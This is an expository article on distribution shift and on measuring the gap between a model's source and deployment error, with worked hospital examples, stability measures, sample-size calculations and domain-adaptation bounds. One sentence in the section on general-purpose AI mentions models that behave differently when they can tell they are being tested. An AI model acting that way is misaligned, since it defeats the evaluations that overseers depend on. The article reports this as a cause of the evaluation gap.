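# Measuring learning stability under distribution shift: the gap between source error and deployment error

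## Source and deployment data, and the error on each

Distribution shift is a difference between source data, the kind developers use to train and test a machine-learning model, and deployment data, the kind the model processes in actual use. For example, a hospital may buy a program for reading chest X-rays that developers built using scans from another city. The patients differ, and perhaps the scanners do too, so the program's error rate at the hospital will usually differ from the rate the developers measured. The error gap is the model's error on deployment data minus its error on source data. A model whose error changes little between the two has high learning stability.

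Learning theorists also use "stability" in a different sense. They call a training procedure stable if swapping a single training example barely changes the resulting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, covers this property and generalization to new distributions in separate chapters. It makes sense to separate them, because a procedure can be stable in this sense and still produce a model that fails in another city.

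### Risk, and what a test score estimates

Each case is a pair of an input x, such as an X-ray, and a label y, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A probability distribution P(X, Y) assigns a frequency to every possible pair in some population, such as all the patients of one hospital in one year. We observe only a sample of cases from P. The training data and the ordinary test data come from the source distribution, P_S. The cases the model is used on come from the target or deployment distribution, P_T. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), defines distribution shift as P_S(X, Y) ≠ P_T(X, Y).

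Training produces a function f that turns an input into a guess at the label. After that, f stays fixed. The same X-ray gets the same reading in both hospitals, so any change in the error has to come from the cases and their labels. (If engineers retrain the model on the new hospital's data, they have a different f, with its own two errors.)

To score a guess, one needs a loss ℓ(f(x), y). For classification the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model on a distribution is its average loss over all the cases that the distribution could produce:

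R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, the average loss of a model f is its long-run share of wrong answers. The source error R_S(f) is the average loss over P_S, the target error R_T(f) is the average loss over P_T, and the error gap is R_T(f) − R_S(f). Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) call such an increase "distributional error" in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* and distinguish it from the error a model already makes on data like its training data.

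Developers can't access P_S directly, so they estimate R_S(f) by counting the model's mistakes on labelled cases held out from training. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, for that count to be a valid estimate of the risk, the test cases must be independent of the model, drawn independently from a single distribution, and sufficiently numerous.

The third condition is the easiest to quantify. If a model errs on 8% of 2,000 test patients, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. With 200,000 patients, it shrinks to 0.06. The first condition is easy to break by accident. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht explain that when a team tries many models on the same test set and keeps the one with the lowest error, that model's test error underestimates its true error, sometimes substantially, because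 the team has in effect used the test answers to choose it.

A source test set of 200,000 patients gives a very precise estimate of R_S(f) but leaves R_T(f) as uncertain as before. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a real case. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, and a held-out test on the same samples would have confirmed it. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption. The high score would have been correct for that mix of patients and students, which no clinic sees, while a doctor has to tell sick older men from healthy ones.

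The gap can also be expected to be positive more often than negative because, as Liu and colleagues point out, training selects f for low risk on the source but not on the target. This is only a tendency, and the error falls if the target contains more of the easy cases.

### Three kinds of shift

One can write a joint distribution as a product in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

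P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is once the input is known. P(Y) is how common each label is, and P(X|Y) is what the inputs look like among cases with a given label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors change and which stay put:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes, P(Y|X) stays the same. ("Covariates" is the statistician's word for inputs.)
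- Label shift: P(Y) changes, P(X|Y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. In the pure case P(X) stays the same.

The definitions are settled enough that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large general-purpose models behind current AI products, uses the same three. The names vary more. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) found that label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift", "class-prior change", "global drift" and several other names.

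*Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A drawn cat is still a cat, so the relation of label to input holds, but the inputs are new. The example is extreme because the source contains no cartoons, so a test on photographs gives no direct evidence about them. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give a milder example, in which a model trained on younger patients is used on an older population. If the source included some older patients, a developer can check how the model did on them. The effect of covariate shift on the error depends on where the model is weak. The error rises if deployment brings more inputs of a kind the model handles badly, and stays the same if the mix changes only among inputs it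 handles equally well.

A change of season can cause label shift for a pneumonia detector. Mohseni and colleagues describe a model trained on X-rays from the summer, when pneumonia is rare, and used in the winter, when it is common. An infected lung looks the same in both seasons. If the model misses 10% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy patients in summer, those rates stay the same in winter because neither P(X|Y) nor the model has changed. But the overall error rises from 2.4% when 5% of the X-rays show pneumonia to 4.4% when 30% do. With the same two rates, a model trained in winter and used in summer would have a negative gap.

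In the same example, about 70% of the patients the model flags in summer have pneumonia, compared with about 95% in winter. The probability of the label given the evidence has changed, although the disease has not. González and colleagues explain that label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well, so a probability that was right for the training data needs correcting after the shift. They distinguish concept shift as a change in both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), whereas label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged.

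The name for a fizzy drink is an everyday example of concept shift. The same can is sold all over the United States, but people call it different things in different regions, so a system that learned the word in one region will get it wrong in another. Butler and colleagues cite a more serious example from medicine, the change from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The old criteria were based on signs of inflammation, and the new ones are based on organ failure. A patient with the same readings could count as septic under one definition and not the other, so a model trained on the old labels would be wrong about some patients even though their measurements hadn't changed.

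*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example of how much error can rise: the pictures stay the same, but the labels are swapped, so that all cats are now "dogs" and all dogs are "cats". A model with 5% error now has 95% error. The pictures alone can't reveal the change, because P(X) is identical before and after. Any method that uses only unlabelled inputs must therefore assume that the relation of label to input has held, or has changed only in some restricted way. Labels would reveal the change, but they tend to arrive late in deployment. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats delayed or missing labels as the normal condition of a deployed model, since often nobody can determine the outcome until well after the prediction.

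The three kinds of shift are idealizations, and they can overlap. González and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and then used on binary numbers, where only 0 and 1 occur. They call this label shift, because the digits 2 to 9 no longer occur and the zeros and ones look the same as before. It also meets the definition of covariate shift, because the frequency of the shapes has changed but the meaning of each shape has not. This overlap arises whenever the input determines the label with certainty. To separate the two kinds, they stipulate that a case counts as covariate shift only if P(X|Y) also changes.

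Real shifts also tend to involve several factors at once, and Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare this happens more often than not. They open with an invented case showing that the statistical type of a shift may not be enough to choose a remedy. A sepsis model does well at the hospital that built it and badly at a second one. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently, treat this as covariate shift, and reweight the original patients to resemble the new ones, which hardly helps. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different numbers, and the right remedy was to calibrate the measurements. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* makes the same distinction for models that predict which customers will leave a company. The recorded inputs can shift because the customers have changed, in which case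 more of them may really be leaving, or because the software that computes the inputs has changed, in which case the true rate of leaving is unchanged.

### A hospital with two groups of patients

In a hypothetical example, developers train and test a diagnostic classifier at a hospital where 80% of patients belong to group A and the rest to group B. The classifier errs on 5% of the patients in group A and 20% of those in group B. At a second hospital that adopts it, the two groups are equally large and the error on group B is 30%.

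| | Share of patients, source | Error, source | Share of patients, new hospital | Error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| All patients | 100% | 8% | 100% | 17.5% |

The source error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The deployment error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. The error gap is 9.5 percentage points.

Two things have changed between the hospitals. The first is the mix of patients, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift, in which the groups are the same but their weights in the total differ. If only the mix had changed, the error within each group would have stayed the same, because the model is fixed and each group would have the same kind of patients and labels. The error on group B changed, so something has changed within the group as well. Its members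 may be older or sicker at the second hospital, which would be covariate shift within B, or the doctors there may apply a different diagnostic rule, which would be concept shift. The 30% figure is compatible with either, and estimating how much each cause contributes to the 9.5 points is a separate statistical problem.

Suppose the second hospital accepts no diagnostic tool with more than 10% error. The tool passes because its developers accurately reported 8% error on their own patients. But for every 1,000 patients, the second hospital should expect 175 wrong diagnoses rather than the 80 it would expect from the report, and 150 of the 175 will be in group B. The hospital based its decision to deploy the tool on the source error, although the harm depends on the target error, which nobody had measured at the time.

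Sometimes deployment error can't be measured in advance, because acting on the model's predictions creates the target distribution. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice and all start wearing Oxfords. This makes them no more likely to repay, so footwear no longer predicts repayment as it did in the source data.

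For general-purpose AI systems, the problem is wider than a change in the frequency of cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the world. Distribution shift, as defined above, explains part of this gap, since no test set covers everything that users will ask. Other causes include benchmarks that measure the wrong skill and models that behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. The report cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

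Researchers study the gap in several ways. Some prove bounds on the target error from assumptions about how the two distributions are related. Others run controlled experiments in which they rebuild or alter a test set, or compare many models on the same pair of datasets. Some develop statistical methods that estimate the target error without labels or estimate how much each cause contributes to a measured gap. Others track deployed models and count their mistakes.

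## Ways to define the gap and measure it with labels

Learning theorists have a formula for their own kind of stability, called algorithmic stability. Let f_S be the model that a training procedure produces from the training set S, and let f_S∖i be the model it produces if someone first deletes the i-th example. The procedure has uniform stability β if, for every training set, every deleted example and every case (x, y),

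|ℓ(f_S(x), y) − ℓ(f_S∖i(x), y)| ≤ β

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 that if β is small enough, the error on the training data is a good guide to the error on new cases from the same distribution. Their theorem doesn't cover cases from a different distribution. For example, a procedure that ignores its training data and always produces a model that answers "no pneumonia" has β = 0, the best possible value. If 5% of X-rays show pneumonia in summer and 30% do in winter, the model's error rises from 5% to 30%, a gap of 25 percentage points.

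### Signed and relative gaps

The error gap is a signed number, the target error minus the source error. For the hospital classifier, it is 17.5% minus 8%, or +9.5 percentage points. In *To Annotate or Not?*, a study of language-processing models on new kinds of text, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) subtract the target error from the source error instead, so the same classifier would get −9.5. Researchers who report accuracy also tend to subtract target from source, but they get +9.5 because accuracy falls when error rises.

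The relative gap divides by the source error:

(R_T(f) − R_S(f)) / R_S(f) = 9.5 / 8 ≈ 119%

This number depends heavily on whether it is computed from error or accuracy. The hospital classifier's error more than doubles, while its accuracy falls from 92% to 82.5%, a relative loss of about 10%.

The signed and relative gaps can also rank models in opposite orders. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict how road users around a self-driving car will move. In one test they held out the 15% of scenes with the most road users irrelevant to the car's driving, and deleted those irrelevant road users from them. The average error of a naive model with no access to the map or to other road users rose from 4.82 metres to 5.13 metres. The error of a stronger model, Wayformer, rose from 0.92 metres to 1.13 metres. The naive model has the smaller relative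 gap (6% against 23%) but the larger signed gap (0.31 metres against 0.21). Navarro and colleagues note that a weak predictor may degrade little because "it had little to lose", and the naive model's error after the shift is still more than four times Wayformer's.

Each model therefore gets two scores, one for quality relative to the naive model and one for stability relative to the same model trained and tested without a shift. Each score averages five error measures, so it can hide large changes in individual measures. The model MTR scored 0.991 for stability on this test, where 1 means no overall change, yet four of its five errors rose by 21% to 26%. The fifth, its collision rate, fell by 39%, probably because many of the road users it could have hit were no longer in the scene. Without the collision rate, the score would be about 0.93.

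### Source Drop and Target Drop

A model can do worse on the target because it learned the wrong things from the source, or because the target is simply harder. To separate the two, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, compare three scores, where higher is better. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source. ST is the score of the same model on the target. TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target. They define

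Source Drop = SS − ST

Target Drop = TT − ST

The Source Drop is the signed gap in terms of scores. The Target Drop compares two different models on the same data. Subtracting one from the other leaves SS − TT, the difference in difficulty between the two domains, so

Source Drop = Target Drop + (SS − TT)

Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three invented domains:

| Trained on → tested on | SS | ST | TT | Source Drop | Target Drop |
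|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A → C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C → A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| C → B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The first two rows have the same Source Drop, but the model trained on A does worse on B than a model trained on B would, and better on C than a model trained on C would. In the third row the score rises by 15 points, so anyone watching only the score would see no problem, even though a model trained on A would score even higher.

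Suppose the second hospital's X-ray machine takes blurrier pictures, and the classifier is right for 92% of patients at the first hospital but only 82.5% at the second. The Source Drop is 9.5 points. If a model trained on the second hospital's own pictures also reaches only 82.5%, the Target Drop is zero. The blur makes the task harder for every model, and retraining on local data won't help, though a better machine might. If the locally trained model reaches 91% instead, the Target Drop is 8.5 points and retraining would remove most of the gap. Patients get the same number of wrong diagnoses in both cases, so the Source Drop matters more for deciding whether to deploy the classifier, while the Target Drop matters more for deciding how to fix it.

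To see how often the two drops disagree in practice, Calderon and colleagues assembled seven language tasks, from judging the sentiment of reviews to writing summaries. Each task had five or six domains, such as book reviews or airline reviews, and each domain had enough labelled data to serve as source or target. They tested 21 models on more than 14,000 shifts. They fine-tuned some of the models, training them further on source examples. The others were large language models that were given only a few source examples in the prompt.

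For the fine-tuned models, both drops were positive in more than half of the shifts in most tasks, so the loss was often real. But a large Source Drop could be misleading. In a task where models had to find the features a review discusses and the reviewer's opinion of each, GPT-4's worst Source Drop was 28.9 points, while its worst Target Drop was 6.9. At least 22 of the 28.9 points must therefore have come from moving to a harder domain. The best fine-tuned model on the same task had a worst Source Drop of 35.3 points and a worst Target Drop of 32.4, so it did lose a lot by training on the wrong domain.

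The difference in difficulty also explained 83% of the variation in Source Drop among fine-tuned models on one reasoning task, but only 6% of the variation in Target Drop. Source Drop includes the difference in difficulty by definition, so the 83% is less independent evidence than it looks. A comparison with word frequencies is somewhat more informative. In sentiment analysis, drops tended to be larger between domains that differed more in vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.73 for Target Drop and 0.43 for Source Drop. In the reasoning task, both correlations were weak (0.16 and 0.02).

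Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, and prefer the Target Drop if only one is available. The trouble is that it's usually the Source Drop that is available. The Target Drop requires enough labelled target data to train a second model, and a developer who had that would often just deploy the second model. It also depends on how well the second model turned out, since a model trained on too little target data makes the Target Drop look small. (Effective robustness, which a later section covers, uses other models with the same source accuracy as the point of comparison.)

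### Shifts that have not happened yet

A developer may want to know how fragile a model is before any target data is available. Statisticians have proposed measures of this fragility under hypothetical shifts that use only labelled source data.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, let the user set the highest tolerable error, y. They then look for the smallest shift that would push the error up to y:

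I_y(P) = inf over Q of { D_KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }

Here P is the source distribution, Q is any hypothetical target distribution, and R is the model's error on a case. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, E_Q[log(Q/P)], which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q gives more weight to cases that are rare in P. A large I_y means only a large shift could raise the average error to y. This approach is appealing because a hospital can more easily say what error it would tolerate than how large a shift it expects, especially in units of Kullback-Leibler divergence.

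Searching every possible Q sounds hopeless, but an older theorem by Donsker and Varadhan reduces the problem to a search for a single number λ:

I_y(P) = sup over λ of { λy − log E_P[exp(λR)] }

The worst Q multiplies each case's frequency by a factor proportional to exp(λR), so cases with high error become more common. Replacing the average over P with an average over the source sample gives an estimate of I_y.

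If R is 1 when a classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, the smallest shift makes wrong answers more common until their share reaches y. I_y then depends only on the source error, so any two models with 8% error get the same stability. Namkoong and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables Z whose frequencies might change, such as age or employment, and setting R to the average error among people with the same Z.

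In the hospital example, let Z be the patient's group. The error is 5% in group A, which makes up 80% of patients, and 20% in group B. The overall error reaches 10% when group B makes up a third of patients, and

I_0.10 = ⅓ log(⅓ / 0.2) + ⅔ log(⅔ / 0.8) ≈ 0.049

A classifier with 8% error in both groups has the same source error as the first, but changing the mix of groups could not raise its error to 10%, so its stability is infinite. By the same calculation, the first classifier would reach 17.5% error only if five-sixths of patients were in group B. At the second hospital it reached 17.5% with only half of patients in group B, because the error within that group had also risen, to 30%. The calculation is valid only if the error at each value of Z stays the same, and source data can't show whether it will. It also excludes any shift that introduces cases absent from the source, because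 the divergence is then infinite.

Namkoong and colleagues tested the idea on a US health survey, using data on low-income people to predict who had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. On 2015 data, three models had nearly equal errors: 14.87% for LightGBM (a method that combines many decision trees), 15.03% for logistic regression and 15.29% for a random forest. The paper's first version reported stability at a threshold of 44% error as 0.64 for LightGBM, 0.71 for the random forest and 0.97 for logistic regression, so LightGBM was the least stable despite having the lowest error. On data from 2016 to 2018, LightGBM's accuracy fell substantially, while that of the other two models did not. LightGBM had relied too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed a lot over those years.

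This is a good result, but the measure wrongly ranked logistic regression, one of the other two models, well above the random forest, when the two did about equally well in later years. Those values came from one choice of ten variables for Z, and Namkoong and colleagues say that nobody yet has a principled way to choose. They call the measure "no panacea" after finding, in simulations of a queueing system, that it was less informative when the actual shift didn't resemble the worst case.

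Gupta and Rothenhäusler, in *The s-value*, propose a closely related measure for statistical findings. For a quantity θ, such as the average effect of a treatment, and a data distribution P₀, they define

s(θ, P₀) = sup over P of { exp(−D_KL(P‖P₀)) : θ(P) = 0 }

The s-value lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means a small shift could reverse the finding. If θ is the model's error minus the tolerable error, then s = exp(−I_y), so the hospital classifier's I_y of 0.049 gives an s-value of 0.95. Gupta and Rothenhäusler are more interested in questions such as whether a job programme that raised earnings in one city would do so in another. They also compute directional s-values, which allow only the distribution of chosen variables to change and keep the distribution of everything else given those variables fixed. If the finding is sensitive to age, for instance, it's worth checking the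 ages of job seekers in the new city before applying the finding there.

One can also fix the size of the shift and look for the highest error. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into those whose distribution must stay fixed (Z), those that may shift given Z (W), and the rest (V). They write

P(V, W, Z) = P(V|W, Z) · P(W|Z) · P(Z)

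and change only the middle factor, P(W|Z). The user picks a fraction, say 40%, and the method finds the 40% of source cases with the highest average error, choosing by W and Z alone and keeping the distribution of Z as it was. If the group is the only variable in the hospital example and it may shift freely, the worst 40% consists of all the patients in group B and an equal number from group A. Their error is 12.5%.

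Being able to choose W and Z makes the measure more realistic. Subbaswamy and colleagues studied a model for diagnosing sepsis and asked how it would perform if doctors ordered a certain lab test more or less often, while demographics and disease rates stayed the same. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B. Using only data from Hospital A, the researchers found that the worst 39% of cases had a 23% ordering rate, and estimated the model's accuracy on them. The model's actual accuracy at Hospital B was about the same as this estimate, well within the 95% confidence interval. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals in the same network with similar patients. The method also can't cover situations missing from the data, so researchers can't use an emergency department's records to estimate how a model would perform in intensive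 care.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) makes the opposite criticism, that the worst case can be too pessimistic. In its simple medical example, the worst case can be one where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital does. The paper proposes describing plausible shifts with a few adjustable parameters and searching only among those.

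All of these methods reweight existing cases. They would miss the hospital whose monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient, because reweighting old readings can't produce new ones. *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows data points to move as well as change weight. The method looks for the smallest combination of these changes that raises the average loss to a chosen level, using optimal transport to define size. Two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, set the penalties for moving and reweighting. If θ₁ is infinite, no point can move, and the method reduces to the earlier Kullback-Leibler measures. The user has to decide what counts as a small change in an input and how heavily to penalize it relative to a change in frequency. In the main version, labels can't change, so the method assumes that the recorded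 labels are right.

### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

Once labelled target data exists, estimating the gap is a matter of ordinary statistics. Suppose developers have 10,000 labelled source cases with 8% error, and the second hospital labels a random sample of 1,000 of its patients and finds 17.5% error. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000 + 0.175 × 0.825 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0123

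The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 9.5 ± 2.4 points. About 95% of the variance comes from the target sample. Raising the source sample to a million cases would barely narrow the interval, while doubling the target sample to 2,000 would narrow it to about ± 1.7. But labelling a new test set for every new domain is slow and costly, as Elsahar and Gallé point out, so researchers have also tried to estimate the gap without target labels.

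A smaller gap takes more labels to detect. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing if the error rises from 8% to 10%, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. It needs roughly 1,500 target labels if it treats the 8% as exactly known:

n ≈ (1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² / 0.02² ≈ 1,500

If the 8% is estimated from 10,000 source cases, the number of labels needed rises to about 1,850. Detecting a rise to 9% would take about 6,000 labels, even if the source error were known. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this calculation because earlier research found that standard test sets in language processing are often too small to detect the differences that papers report. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research that found the usual formula for the confidence interval unreliable with a few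 hundred cases or fewer.

### Clustered data

These formulas are valid only for independent cases. Ten X-rays of the same patient are not ten independent cases, since a model that misreads one will probably misread others. The same goes for pictures from one wildlife camera or questions from one user. With m cases per cluster and a correlation ρ between the errors in a cluster, the variance grows by a factor of

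1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 1,000 target X-rays come from 100 patients with ten each, and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The X-rays then carry as much information as 270 independent ones, and the interval for the gap widens from ± 2.4 points to ± 4.6. Detecting a rise to 10% takes about 5,700 labels instead of 1,500. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports a similar problem in popular tests of language models, where standard errors that account for clusters can be more than three times as large as the naive ones.

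Having few clusters is worse. Suppose 1,000 pictures come from five cameras, 200 from each, and ρ is only 0.05. The variance grows elevenfold, and with so few cameras the multiplier should be about 2.8 instead of 1.96. The interval for the gap is then roughly ± 11 points, so a measured gap of 9.5 points is compatible with no gap. To narrow the interval, the evaluator needs more cameras. More pictures from the same five would hardly help, because they can't bring the standard error below 3.8 points.

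In practice, ρ is unknown too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* recommends using earlier estimates of ρ to plan a test, but notes that small pilot studies usually estimate it badly. The standard corrections for clustering also underestimate standard errors when there are few clusters, and many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. With a single source of each kind, no correction can estimate the variation between sources.

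### Subgroups

Even a precisely measured average gap may not match the gap for any group. In the hospital example, the gap is zero for group A and 10 points for group B. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If two equally large groups both start at 10% error and move to 4% and 16%, the overall gap is zero, although the second group now gets many more wrong answers.

Measuring each group separately takes more labels. If half of the 1,000 target patients are in group B, their 30% error has an interval of about ± 4 points. With only 50 patients in the group, the interval is about ± 13 points. An evaluator who wants a useful figure for a small group should sample extra patients from it, then weight the groups by their true shares when computing the overall error. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If none of 20 groups has really changed, testing each at the 5% level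 will still flag one on average. Corrections such as Holm's method, which *evalci* applies to comparisons between models, reduce false alarms but make real changes in small groups harder to detect.

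## What theory proves about error on a new distribution

Because target labels are often late or expensive, learning theorists have asked what they can prove about target error using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known result, an upper bound on target error for binary classification. The bound adds to the source error one term for the change in inputs and another for the change in labels. Much of the later theory tries to tighten or estimate one of these terms.

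### A first bound

Let g_S(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1 in the source, and g_T(x) the same probability in the target. Under covariate shift they are equal. To compare the inputs, Ben-David and colleagues start with the L1 divergence:

d₁(P_S, P_T) = 2 sup over B of |P_S(B) − P_T(B)|

B is any set of inputs, and the formula looks for the set whose frequency changes most. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that share no inputs. Their Theorem 1 is

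R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + d₁(P_S, P_T) + min{ E_S|g_S − g_T|, E_T|g_S − g_T| }

The proof goes from the source error, R_S(f), to the target error in two steps. The first step keeps the source inputs but gives them the labels they would have in the target. This changes the error by at most the average difference between the two labelling rules, E_S|g_S − g_T|. The second step replaces the source inputs with target inputs. At worst, f is wrong on every input that becomes more common, so the error rises by at most d₁. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives E_T in place of E_S, and one can use whichever average is smaller.

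In the hospital example, suppose the patient's group is the only input. Group B grows from 20% to 50% of patients, so d₁ = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The error in group B rises from 20% to 30%, so the label probabilities there differ by 0.1, which averages 0.02 over the source patients. The target error is therefore at most 8% + 60% + 2% = 70%. It is actually 17.5%. (The last step of the proof is wasteful. Half of d₁ would be enough, which lowers the limit to 40%.)

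d₁ is easy to compute for two groups, but nobody can estimate it for X-rays, because no two images are identical to the last pixel. If B is the set of images in the source sample, it contains all of that sample and none of the target sample, so the divergence computed from the samples is 2 even if both came from the same hospital. Ben-David and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no method can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The measure is also too strict, since it counts changes in sets of inputs unrelated to any mistake the model could make.

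### Divergence relative to a class of models

Both problems shrink if B has to be a set that some limited class of models can pick out. Let H be the class from which training chooses a model, such as all classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. The H-divergence is

d_H(P_S, P_T) = 2 sup over h in H of |P_S(h(X) = 1) − P_T(h(X) = 1)|

The H-divergence depends heavily on the choice of H. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes two extremes. The divergence is zero for every pair of distributions if H contains only the models "always 0" and "always 1", and it equals the L1 divergence if H contains every possible model. Finite samples are enough to estimate the H-divergence when H has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. For flat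 boundaries in a space of 1,600 features, the VC dimension is 1,601.

What matters for the error is where a model is wrong, and without target labels nobody can see that. But anyone can see where two models disagree. Ben-David and colleagues therefore define the symmetric-difference class HΔH. For every pair of models h and h′ in H, it contains a function that equals 1 where the two disagree and 0 where they agree. Write R_S(h, h′) for the share of source inputs on which h and h′ disagree, and R_T(h, h′) for the share of target inputs. The divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest change in disagreement for any pair, so for every pair

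|R_S(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH

The proof also needs the best single model for both distributions. Call it f*, the model in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, and call that sum λ:

λ = R_S(f*) + R_T(f*)

The model f* now stands in for the true labels. If f is wrong about a case, then either f* is wrong about it too or f and f* disagree. This is the triangle inequality for classification error. It gives

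R_T(f) ≤ R_T(f*) + R_T(f, f*)

≤ R_T(f*) + R_S(f, f*) + ½ d_HΔH

≤ R_T(f*) + R_S(f) + R_S(f*) + ½ d_HΔH

= R_S(f) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

The second line replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source and adds half the divergence. The third uses the triangle inequality again, because if f and f* disagree about a source case, at least one of them is wrong. The derivation doesn't assume covariate shift. It also works with source and target exchanged, so the error can't rise or fall by more than ½ d_HΔH + λ.

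### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

To estimate a divergence, mark each unlabelled source input 0 and each unlabelled target input 1, and look for the classifier that separates them best. If it misassigns a share e_S of the source inputs and e_T of the target inputs, the divergence between the samples is

2(1 − (e_S + e_T))

If the best classifier can only guess, it gets half of each side wrong and the divergence is 0. If it misassigns 25% of each side, the divergence is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, which adds 50 percentage points to the bound. A model with 8% source error then has a target error of at most 58% plus λ.

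The computed limit on error is valid only if the classifier is the best one in HΔH. Finding the best one is computationally intractable even for flat boundaries, so in practice people train a classifier and hope it is close to the best. If a better one exists, the estimated divergence is too low, and the true error can exceed the computed limit.

The divergence can also be large because of differences that don't affect the model's error. If each hospital prints its name in the corner of its X-rays, a classifier can tell the two hospitals apart almost perfectly. This adds nearly 100 points to the bound, even if the pneumonia model ignores the names.

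An early experiment has a milder version of this problem. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program to label words by part of speech, using 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing a word: all 3 million original features, a random compression of them to 200 numbers, and structural correspondence learning, which compresses them so that features that behave alike in both kinds of text get similar values.

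| Representation | Source training loss | Estimated divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

A divergence of 1.796 means that a classifier confused the two kinds of text only about 5% of the time. Half of that divergence would add 90 percentage points to the bound, but the target error was 25.3%. The random compression made the two kinds of text look almost alike, but it had the highest target error of the three because it also destroyed much of the information needed to label the words. A low divergence therefore suggests a low target error only if the source error is also low.

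### The cost of finite samples

The full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating the divergence. Let d be the VC dimension of H and m′ the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

where d̂_HΔH is the divergence between the two samples. For d = 100, m′ = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the new term is

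4√[(200 × 12.21 + 3.69) / 100,000] ≈ 0.63

The term is 63 percentage points. The factor of 4 seems to be twice what the proof requires, but a factor of 2 would still give 31 points. With the formula as printed, reducing the term to 5 points would take about 23 million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. A VC dimension of 100 is also tiny for a modern neural network.

For the model with 8% source error, the bound on target error is 8% + 50% + 63% = 121%, before adding λ. No error rate exceeds 100%, so this bound holds whatever the gap is. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. A bound below 100% rules out some target errors, but it still doesn't estimate the gap. A bound of 40%, for example, is compatible with a target error of 39% or 3%.

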